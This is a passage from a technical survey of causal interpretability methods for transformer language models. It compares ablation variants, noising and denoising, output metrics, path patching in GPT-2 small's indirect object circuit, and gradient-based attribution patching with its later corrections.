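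"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compared the methods on the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. By the paper's definition, most of what the older methods measure is therefore spoofing. Optimal ablation also had the highest rank correlation with scores from matched corrupted prompts, at 0.91, against about 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. It reduces spoofing but can't rule it out, since any constant might convey information to later components. It also requires a separate optimisation for each component.

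False information can also be the object of study. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, took the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and replaced the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP block at the final position with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The right answer, "Yahoo", fell from first place to 95th. They then compared such swaps with zero ablation on 500 pairs of factual prompts. With $Y$ as the logit difference of the intact model and $Y_c$ as the logit difference after the intervention on component $c$, both scores have the form

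$$S(c) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_c)^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Among the model's 24 attention sublayers and MLP blocks, the first MLP block ranked first by swapping but ninth by zero ablation, and its swap score was 2.3 times its zero score. Guo and colleagues interpret a higher swap score as a sign that the component carries content the answer depends on. When the zero score is higher, they conclude that later layers need some output from the component, largely regardless of its content.

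Li and Janson would presumably count part of the swap score as spoofing. The two studies measure different quantities, so their results don't contradict each other.

### States the model does not normally reach

Zero ablation and noise can both produce activations unlike any that occur in the model's ordinary use. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for signs of this on the indirect object task. They corrupted the second mention of the subject either by adding noise to its embedding or by replacing it with the other name. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings.

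On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave the indirect object 58% of their attention on average. Replacing the name produced the same pattern with the two names' roles swapped, as expected, because the corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence with the opposite answer. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the indirect object (26%) and the first mention of the subject (21%). The noise therefore disrupted the name movers' usual behaviour as well as removing information. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads brought the logit difference to 1.04 with name replacement but only 0.49 with noise. Some noise experiments also gave L0H10 a negative score, even though this duplicate-token head helps with the task on clean prompts.

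In the much larger GPT-2 XL, adding noise produced a clear peak of importance for factual recall in the early-middle MLP blocks, two to five times as high as the peak from replacing names. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the peak is an illusion, and replacement gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

Activations from a real prompt are safer, but not completely safe. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show why with a geometrical example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's normal states fill a circle of radius $r$ around the origin, with $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the circle. Something similar can happen when one head's output comes from a corrupted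 prompt and all the others come from the clean one.

Whether an unusual state matters depends on how it affects later layers. If its unusual directions have no effect on them, the result remains valid. But if the state activates a pathway that no ordinary prompt uses, the experiment can produce the expected answer by the wrong mechanism. Grant and colleagues constructed synthetic examples of this. They also showed that interventions produce unusual states in real language models, but those experiments altered directions or used autoencoder reconstructions, so they don't measure how often replacing whole heads gives misleading results.

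Some software now checks for it. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score responses during training, fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's normal outputs. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance of the replacement, a distance in standard deviations that allows for correlations between dimensions:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

By default, the library flags distances above 2 and treats a flagged replacement as suspect if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two runs. A typical sample from a Gaussian in 768 dimensions has $D \approx \sqrt{768} \approx 28$, so a cutoff of 2 makes sense only for very few dimensions or after rescaling. A large effect also doesn't prove that a flagged replacement acted through a spurious pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) scores detectors of this kind on cases where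 the truth about the intervention is known, which earlier work had not done.

### Noising and denoising

With a clean and a corrupted prompt, the replacement can go in either direction. Denoising takes three runs:

1. Run the clean prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the result.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with one component's output replaced by its saved clean value.

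If $Y$ is the output measure, the share of the clean behaviour that the component restores is

$$\text{denoising score} = \frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Noising reverses the roles. The analyst saves outputs from the corrupted run, puts one of them into the clean run, and measures how much of the behaviour is lost:

$$\text{noising score} = \frac{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{patched}}}{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

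Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If restoring a head raises the logit difference on the corrupted prompt to −1.8, the head's denoising score is 1.2/6 = 0.2. If corrupting the same head lowers the logit difference on the clean prompt to 0.6, its noising score is 2.4/6 = 0.4.

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether a component's clean output is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two scores can disagree when components depend on one another or perform the same function. Zero and mean ablation resemble noising because they also damage a clean run. Testing every component separately takes one run per component for each pair of prompts. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, so testing them on 500 pairs takes 78,000 runs. For large models, researchers often use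 gradient estimates instead.

The corrupted prompt determines which parts of a circuit these tests can detect. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the options include:

| First two names | Name in the second clause | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John | Mary | which name is the answer, and its position |
| John, Mary | Mary | which name is the answer, but not its position |
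| Mary, John | Alice | whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice, Bob | Carol | all of the above |

Zhang and Nanda changed only the name in the second clause, restored heads one at a time, and measured the logit difference. They detected only one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads this way. When they instead corrupted the two names in the first clause, they detected all three name movers with nearly every variant of the method. A head's absence from one set of results is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small changes to the prompt when searching for components and a wide variety of changes when testing a finished circuit.

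### Choosing the output measure

An invented example shows how much the measure matters. The vocabulary consists of "Mary", "John" and 148 other tokens, each with a logit of 0. Head A raises the logit of every name by 2, and head B lowers the logit of "John" by 2.

| | Intact | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Mary" | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Logit of "John" | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Logit difference | 3 | 3 | 1 |
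| Probability of "Mary" | 49% | 12% | 42% |
| KL divergence from intact model | 0 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Most probable token | Mary | Mary | Mary |

Logit difference ranks B as important and gives A no importance. The probability of the right answer ranks A far above B, and KL divergence, which compares the whole output distribution before and after the intervention, also puts A first. Accuracy ranks them equally because "Mary" remains the top choice throughout. Logit difference is the most useful measure for studying how the model distinguishes the two names. A study of how the model predicts that a name should come next would need another measure, because logit difference misses heads like A that contribute to that prediction.

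Another advantage of logit difference is that components add vectors to the residual stream, so they tend to change logits by fixed amounts. The resulting change in probability depends on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The log-probability of the right answer reflects these changes better than the probability does, but it hardly rises once the answer is nearly certain.

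The choice of metric also affected where in the prompt a computation appeared to take place. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored groups of five adjacent MLP blocks at each token of the subject in factual prompts. The total effect at the last token of the subject was 4.3 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.2 times when measured by logit difference.

Probability can miss components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's denoising experiments on the indirect object task, the corrupted run gave the original answer a probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. They counted a head as detected if its score was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for negative scores meant −0.027 or below. L11H10, a negative name mover, scored −0.022, so it did not count as detected. With all three names replaced,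 the starting probability was only 0.0005, and probability missed both negative name movers, while the logit difference detected them.

Logit difference can mislead too, because the corrupted run in a denoising experiment usually favours the wrong answer. In the earlier case, the clean logit difference is 3 and the corrupted one is −3. A patch that only damages the model, making the two names equally likely, gives a logit difference of 0 and therefore a denoising score of 0.5, even though it restores nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend looking at the separate logits or log-probabilities of the two answers.

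Accuracy is a poor measure of a component's importance when a model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. Huang tested GPT-2 small on a copying task, where its accuracy was 99.5%, and on addition, where it was 0%. Ablation could not lower accuracy on addition, and on the copying task, ablating a head could considerably reduce the model's confidence without changing its top answer. Log-probability could vary on both tasks. Accuracy is more useful for testing a complete circuit, where the aim is to check that the model still answers correctly.

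### Recommended practice and later changes

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing tokens instead of adding noise wherever a suitable replacement exists, measuring logit difference instead of probability, and trying corruptions of different tokens. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda recommended corrupted prompts over zero and mean ablation in most situations. They suggested starting with coarse units, then moving to finer ones, and finally to connections between components. They also advised computing several output measures, at least one of them continuous and roughly linear in the logits.

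Much of this is still in use. Guo and colleagues measure logit difference, and automatic searches for circuits usually use corrupted prompts. But zero ablation is still used too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used corrupted prompts to find circuits, then tested them by setting components to zero and measuring accuracy. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* also used zero ablation, partly because mean ablation often failed to distinguish one group of heads from another. It treated a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads' complete output.

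Simpler methods persist partly because many tasks have no natural corrupted prompt. Two names in a template are easy to exchange, but a long reasoning problem may have no matched counterpart. Li and Janson give this as an argument for optimal ablation, which needs no second prompt. The larger change since 2024 is that researchers have less trust in swapping in real activations. The earlier guides presented real activations mainly as a remedy for unnatural states, whereas Grant and colleagues show that they can also cause such states.

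### Direct, indirect and total effects

The total effect of ablating component $c$ includes both the loss of what it adds directly to the final residual stream and the changes in later components:

$$\text{TE}(c) = Y(r_L) - Y(\tilde r_L)$$

Here $r_L$ is the final residual stream of the intact run, $\tilde r_L$ is the final stream of the run with $c$ ablated, and $Y$ is the output measure as a function of the stream. To isolate the direct effect, the analyst lets the intact run finish and exchanges the component's output only at the end. If $z$ is the original output and $\tilde z$ is the replacement, this gives

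$$\text{DE}(c) = Y(r_L) - Y(r_L - z + \tilde z)$$

For the indirect effect, the analyst ablates the component throughout the run and restores its original output at the end, so that only the changes in later components remain:

$$\text{IE}(c) = Y(r_L) - Y(\tilde r_L - \tilde z + z)$$

If $Y$ is the logit difference and the divisor in the final layer normalisation stays fixed, the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Suppose a head directly contributes 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.0, and its replacement would contribute 0.2. The direct effect is then 1.8. If the logit difference after ablation is 2.4, the total effect is only 0.6, so the indirect effect is −1.2, which means that later components offset most of the direct loss.

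Direct logit attribution is a quicker way to estimate the direct contribution, and it requires no intervention. It projects the component's output onto the direction that separates the two answers:

$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{z \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})}{s}$$

The vectors $u_{\text{right}}$ and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ are the two answers' columns in the unembedding matrix, with the fixed parts of the final normalisation folded in, and $s$ is the normalisation's divisor on that run. The score equals the direct effect of zero ablation with $s$ held fixed. It takes little compute because a single run scores all components, but it leaves out their effects through later layers. In Guo and colleagues' test of factual recall, for instance, the first MLP block ranked 11th out of 24 by this score.

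Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) tested how well this kind of projection identifies important heads. They studied a classifier that detects prompt injection (text written to hijack a language model's instructions), using 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks. One ranking used the projection alone, and another multiplied it by measures of how much the head and its layer contribute to the residual stream. They ablated the top six heads from each. When the rankings were based on correctly detected attacks, the model lost 161 detections after ablation by projection and 257 after ablation by the combined score. When they were based on correctly recognised harmless prompts, the losses were 273 and 138. These losses are small compared with the roughly 10,000 attacks, and neither ranking was better in both cases. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may represent information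 differently from earlier ones, so projecting an early output directly onto the logits can be misleading.

Direct and indirect effects can also reflect different functions of the same head. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B, a head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". They ran the model on 128 passages of ordinary text, found where ablating the head made the next token harder to predict, and sorted those places by what the head seemed to be doing. The table gives each behaviour's share of the total increase in loss.

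| Effect and ablation | Successor | Acronym | Greater-than | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, resample | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Indirect, mean | 6.5% | 2.8% | 12% | 9.0% |
| Indirect, resample | 5.8% | 2.7% | 11% | 8% |
| Total, mean | 27% | 8.2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Total, resample | 30% | 6.5% | 11% | 6.2% |

Under direct mean ablation, the method used in the main analysis, the successor share was 38%. The choice between mean and resample ablation made little difference for this head. Succession accounts for about a third of the direct effect but only about 6% of the indirect effect, so the head seems to perform this function mostly by writing directly to the logits, as Gould and colleagues also conclude. However, the percentages are shares within each row, so they don't show how large the total indirect effect is.

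### Path patching, from the logits backwards

A total effect doesn't show which route it takes. Path patching does, because it changes only what a component sends to chosen receivers.

Wang and colleagues did path patching in four runs of the model. The original prompt is an ordinary example of the indirect object identification task, and the new prompt uses the same template with three unrelated names.

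1. Run the new prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the original prompt and save all activations.
3. Run the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the new prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, let the MLP blocks recompute, and save the input that would now reach the receivers.
4. Run the original prompt normally, except that the receivers get the saved input. Everything after them recomputes.

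The score for a path from sender $h$ to receivers $R$ is the fall in logit difference between the second run and the fourth:

$$\text{PE}(h \to R) = Y_{\text{original}} - Y_{\text{run 4}}$$

Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. Routes through MLP blocks stay open, so Wang and colleagues' definition of a head's direct effect on the logits is broader than the one in the successor-head study.

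"Interpretability in the Wild" first patched the path from each of the 144 heads to the logits at the final position, averaging the effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Only a few heads near the end of the model had a large effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised it.

The scores identify these heads but don't show what they do, so Wang and colleagues examined the three positive ones. On average, these heads gave the indirect object 59% of their attention. The more attention they gave a name, the more strongly they wrote in the direction of that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). These findings and the test of their weights described earlier are the basis for the label "name mover".

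The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Other heads could influence the name movers through their queries, keys or values. Wang and colleagues focused on the queries at the final position. They set the values aside because the name movers seemed simply to copy the names they attended to, and the keys because the indirect object comes early in the sentence, before either name is repeated.

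Four senders (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) caused a significant drop in the logit difference when the name movers' queries were the receivers. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from the indirect object towards the first mention of the subject. The four heads must normally reduce attention to the subject, so they are called "S-inhibition heads". They give 51% of their attention to the second mention of the subject. Wang and colleagues then made these heads the receivers and traced the circuit back to the duplicate-token and induction heads.

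This procedure found components that single-head patching missed, but each step depends on the one before. The choice to trace only the queries rested on a plausible argument, and that step would have missed a head that acted mainly through the name movers' keys or values.

### Negative scores

A positive score means that removing a component makes the right answer less likely relative to the wrong one. A negative score means that removing it helps, as with the two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10. Wang and colleagues multiplied name tokens by these heads' value and output matrices, with the sign reversed, and the same name was among the top five output tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

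Ranking components by signed score puts negative heads at the bottom of the list, so analysts who keep only the highest scores can easily leave them out. A circuit chosen this way can seem better than it is. Suppose that four heads contribute 2, 2, 1 and −2 to the full model's logit difference of 3. A circuit with one of the strong positive heads and the weak one also scores 3, yet it omits the other strong positive head and the negative head. Heimersheim and Nanda called this an unsolved problem in 2024.

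Ranking heads by absolute value keeps the negative heads but doesn't distinguish heads that support the answer from heads that oppose it. In the example, three heads get the same absolute score of 2, although removing the two positive ones lowers the logit difference by 4 and removing one positive and one negative head leaves it unchanged. The squared scores of Guo and colleagues also discard the sign. Taking the absolute value of the average can also miss heads that affect the output, because a head that contributes 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest scores 0. In the prompt-injection classifier, L11H6 was among the heads that pushed most strongly towards "attack" on some harmless prompts and towards "harmless" on others. A study can preserve this information by reporting both the signed average and the average absolute effect per prompt.

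KL divergence is another way to keep negative heads in a circuit, because it counts any change from the full model's output as an error, even an improvement. It also counts changes in the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the task.

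## Estimating importance from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component or edge, so scoring the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 500 pairs of prompts takes more than 16 million runs. Finer units, such as neurons, require far more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

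Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair. A forward pass is an ordinary run of the model. A backward pass starts from the output and computes gradients, the rate at which the output measure changes as each internal activation changes.

### The first-order estimate

Let $z$ be a component's output on the clean prompt and $z'$ its output on the corrupted prompt. Putting $z'$ into the clean run changes the output measure $Y$ by $\Delta = Y(z') - Y(z)$. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve $Y$ with its tangent at $z$:

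$$\hat\Delta = (z' - z)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial z}$$

The two forward passes give $z$ and $z'$ for every component, and the backward pass gives every gradient. Each component's estimate then takes one dot product. A negative result means patching would lower the output measure, so the component supports the right answer.

The estimate is exact when $Y$ is linear in the component's output. The logit difference is linear in the output of a last-layer head if the head acts only through the final residual stream and the normalisation divisor stays fixed. Suppose the logit difference rises by 1.2 per unit of the head's first output coordinate and falls by 0.4 per unit of its second. If the clean output is (2, 1) and the corrupted output is (0.5, 1), the estimate and the true effect are both −1.5 × 1.2 = −1.8.

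A softmax can make the gradient estimate far too small. Suppose a head divides its attention between "Mary" and one other token. The attention score, which is the input to the softmax, is $t$ for "Mary" and 0 for the other token, so the weight on "Mary" is $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Suppose also that the head contributes $4\sigma(t)$ to the logit difference and that the corrupted key lowers $t$ from 8 to −2. The weight on "Mary" falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, so the true effect is −3.52. The gradient at $t = 8$ is only $4\sigma(8)(1-\sigma(8)) \approx 0.0013$, which gives an estimate of −10 × 0.0013 = −0.013. Stronger attention to "Mary" on the clean prompt makes the estimate even smaller, because the curve is flatter there.

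### From head masks to edges

Gradient scores for heads predate most circuit research. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, wanted to know which heads they could prune from a trained model. They gave each head an on-off switch $\xi_h$, as in zero ablation, and asked how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ was to it:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|a_h^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial a_h}\right|$$

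The second form follows from the chain rule. Apart from the sign, it is the attribution patching estimate with zero as the replacement output. It needs no corrupted prompt, so one forward and one backward pass are enough. The absolute value is inside the average, so opposite effects on different examples don't cancel. Michel and colleagues also rescaled the scores within each layer.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" (Michel et al., 2019) removed heads in order of score, lowest first. Performance did not drop noticeably until a translation model had lost 20% of its heads and a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another had lost 40%.

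Neel Nanda's attribution patching replaced the zero with an activation from a corrupted prompt. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, then applied it to edges, which gave edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the score is

$$\hat\Delta_{uv} = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial h_v}$$

where $h_v$ is the input of $v$. Each edge adds a dot product but no further run of the model, so scoring all the edges still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

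Syed and colleagues compared these estimates with exact patching on a small model that completes Python docstrings. The two matched weakly ($R^2$ = 0.27), and they judged that attribution patching overestimated effects about twofold. For one outlying edge, they moved the activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value. The logit difference rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the slope at the clean value overestimated the effect. The estimate can therefore be too large, as it was here, or too small, as in a saturated softmax. Attribution patching still recovered published circuits about as well as ACDC, a slower automatic search based on exact patching.

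Edge attribution patching (EAP) can't use KL divergence from the intact model as its output measure. On the clean run, that divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and every edge scores 0.

### Averaging gradients along a path

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces the problem of flat gradients by measuring them at several points between the two prompts. With $x$ and $x'$ as the clean and corrupted token embeddings, the score is

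$$\hat\Delta_{uv} = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial Y\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial h_v}$$

Hanna and colleagues found $m = 5$ sufficient, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP. KL divergence also becomes usable, because its gradient is not zero at the blended inputs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) treats this combination as a separate method, EAP-IG-KL, which doesn't need a logit difference designed for the task.

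In the softmax example, suppose the attention score moves in a straight line from −2 to 8. Using the gradients at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 gives an estimate of −3.00, much closer to the true effect of −3.52 than the earlier estimate of −0.013. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) instead uses the gradients at the midpoints of the five intervals. In the example, this gives −3.57. With $m$ intervals, the error shrinks as $1/m^2$ for midpoints but only as $1/m$ for endpoints, with almost the same amount of computation.

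On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with exact patching scores, always higher than EAP scores did. However, their total error was not consistently lower than EAP's, and they agreed better with the exact ranking only among roughly the top 50 edges. One likely reason is that a blended prompt changes every component at once, whereas an exact patch changes one edge and leaves the other inputs clean. Adding more steps therefore doesn't make the score converge on the exact effect. The score would converge if a single component's output were moved from clean to corrupted while the prompt stayed clean, but this requires separate passes for every component.

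### AtP\*: saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues searched Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters for components with large true effects but small estimates. They found two common causes of these underestimates and corrected both in a method called AtP\*.

The first cause is attention saturation, as in the example. Their correction, the QK fix, computes the softmax step exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, it combines the corrupted query with the clean keys to get new attention weights $A'$, and the estimate becomes

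$$\hat\Delta_Q = (A' - A)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A}$$

A key affects the attention of every later position, so its score is the sum of such terms over the queries that can attend to it. In the example, the weight on "Mary" changes by −0.88 and the gradient with respect to that weight is 4. Their product, −3.52, is the exact effect. Applying the fix to all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

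The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose a head has a direct effect of −2.0 and an indirect effect of +1.6, for a total of −0.4. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 25%, the estimated total is −2.0 + 2.0 = 0, and the head appears to have no effect.

GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once for each of the $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then combines the results:

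$$\hat c_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat\Delta_{\ell}\big|\right]$$

Here $\hat\Delta_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. The divisor is $L - 1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives 0. If the head's whole indirect effect passes through one later layer, blocking that layer gives −2.0 and blocking any other gives 0, so the score is 2.0/11 = 0.18. This is still below the true size of 0.4, but the head no longer scores 0.

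On a prompt about cities and countries, most of the improvement for attention components came from the QK fix. GradDrop recovered a few neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low. It helped less when scores were averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts, the QK fix alone for attention over many pairs, and plain attribution patching for MLP neurons over many pairs.

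Kramár and colleagues treat all these scores as a first filter. The analyst then patches the top-ranked components exactly, which exposes any that scored too high but misses any that scored too low. To limit that risk, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and derive a statistical upper bound on the largest effect still missing. They tested how well the scores rank components, not how accurately they estimate effect sizes, so an AtP\* score is better evidence that a component is worth patching than of how large its effect is.

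### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Two methods from 2025 run the same passes as attribution patching but change what the backward pass computes. One of them, relevance patching (Rezaei Jafari, 2025, *RelP*), replaces gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for distributing the output backward through the layers by fixed rules. Some of these rules keep the total constant from layer to layer, and others reduce noise. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on the indirect object task, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching.

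Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, aimed at a different target, the effect of changing several interacting parts together. Their method is called Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). It starts from the gradient of the output measure with respect to an attention score $t_j$:

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial t_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k), \qquad g_k = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_k}$$

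If all the positions with substantial weight carry the same information, the differences $g_j - g_k$ vanish, and so does the gradient. For example, suppose the attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions with values 1, 1 and 0. Lowering either of the first two scores shifts weight to the other and leaves the output at 1, but lowering both shifts weight to the third position and reduces the output. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found it in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset.

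Unlike saturation, this is no fault of the linear approximation. An exact patch of either score would also show no effect. GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax at temperature 2, which flattens the weights so that positions with different values count for more. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 in the same example, the gradient for the first score rises from about 0.010 to 0.021.
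- It treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, so that rescaling of the other components doesn't offset a component's effect.
- It halves gradients wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input.

The third change corrects double counting. If an input of 3 produces a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, their product is 180, and setting the input to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient of the product is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, so the linear estimate is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true change. Halving the estimate corrects this example, but Edin and colleagues concede that halving is crude, because one head's output may feed the query much more than the key.

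They also say that the joint effect is the right target only if a change alters the interacting attention scores together, and GIM assumes throughout that it does. A high GIM score can therefore disagree with an exact single patch without either being wrong. GIM did well on the MIB benchmark, and its three changes helped much more together than separately.

### Estimating and repairing the error

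Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, carry the Taylor expansion one term further. With $\delta = z' - z$,

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $Y$ with respect to the component's output, and the remainder $\Phi$ shrinks with the cube of $\delta$. The curvature that matters comes mostly from the rest of the network. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

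They use the second-order term to correct the estimate and to check whether it is reliable. The reliability score $|\delta^{\top} H \delta| / (2|\hat\Delta|)$ is the size of this term relative to the estimate, and a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate itself. In the saturated example the score is 5, which indicates that the estimate is unreliable. Adding the term hardly helps, moving the estimate only from −0.013 to −0.080, because the curvature at $t = 8$ is also almost zero. Splitting the change into five steps and recomputing both terms at each gives −3.80. Zhang and Wang also split large changes into steps, and with five steps they reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

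Each correction takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, and the formula requires a separate calculation for each component. An exact patch of one component takes a single forward pass, so exact patching seems better for a short list of doubtful heads.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that many components' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. For MLP neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates exactly. A head's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned from a set of calibration prompts reduced the error in estimates of heads'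 average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%, without any exact patches on the new prompts.

The table gives the cost of each method for one pair of prompts, in a model with $L$ layers.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of $N$ components or edges | $N + 2$ | 0 |
| Michel head score (one prompt, no pair) | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching, on nodes or edges | 2 | 1 |
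| EAP-IG with $m$ steps | about $m + 1$ | $m$ |
| Attribution patching with QK fix | under 4 | 1 |
| AtP\* (QK fix and GradDrop) | under 4 | $L + 1$ |
| Relevance patching | 2 | 1 |
| GIM | 2 | 1 |
| Second-order correction, per component | 1 | 2 |

### Gradient size and ablation in small models

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) tested a cruder score, the size of the gradient alone. Ye trained transformers to reverse or sort lists of integers. Each model had four layers, each with four heads and one MLP block, for a total of 20 components. The training lists held three to seven numbers and the test lists eight to eleven. Ye picked a test length at which the model got between 20% and 75% of lists completely right.

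The gradient score was the average size of the loss gradient with respect to a component's value or output weights, adjusted for their number. The causal score was the drop in accuracy after mean ablation. The rank correlation between the two scores averaged 0.72 over nine training runs on the reversal task and 0.27 over ten runs on the sorting task, where single runs ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Zero ablation gave similar averages of 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting.

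Ye calls components "gradient bloats" if they rank at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and "hidden heroes" if they rank at least six places lower. On the sorting task, most bloats were in layer 1 and most heroes in layer 3, counting layers from 0. Gradients were larger in the early layers, averaging 0.172 in layer 1 and 0.052 in layer 3, which would raise early heads in the gradient ranking regardless of their function.

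On the sorting task, ablating a single bloat reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating a model's bloats together reduced it by 43.8 points. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the single ablations predict, but this ratio compares the loss from several components with the loss from one. Ye's counts average about 3.5 bloat heads per model, so the single losses would add up to about 11 points. The joint loss was about four times that sum, which is still strong evidence that the components compensate for one another.

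When Ye removed the top two components of each kind, removing the heroes caused the larger loss on reversal (36.4 points, against 10.1 for the bloats), while removing the bloats caused the larger loss on sorting (25.4 points, against 13.9 for the heroes). Some of the disagreement between gradients and single ablation on sorting may therefore come from ablation underrating a group of redundant heads rather than the gradient overrating them.

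Ye's experiment doesn't establish that gradient scores would do worse in language models. Ye argues that they should, because simple algorithmic tasks should be the easiest case, but the score tested leaves out the change in activation, which is half of the attribution patching formula. Its poor result therefore doesn't show that EAP or AtP\* would do poorly. With only 20 components, each one also accounts for a large share of the computation, and Kramár and colleagues expect smaller units to behave more linearly. In addition, the models were run on lists longer than any in their training, where they often failed. Small models can show that a failure is possible and make its cause easy to examine, but measuring how often it happens in language models requires exact patching in those models, which Ye leaves to future work.

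### What exact scores would still miss

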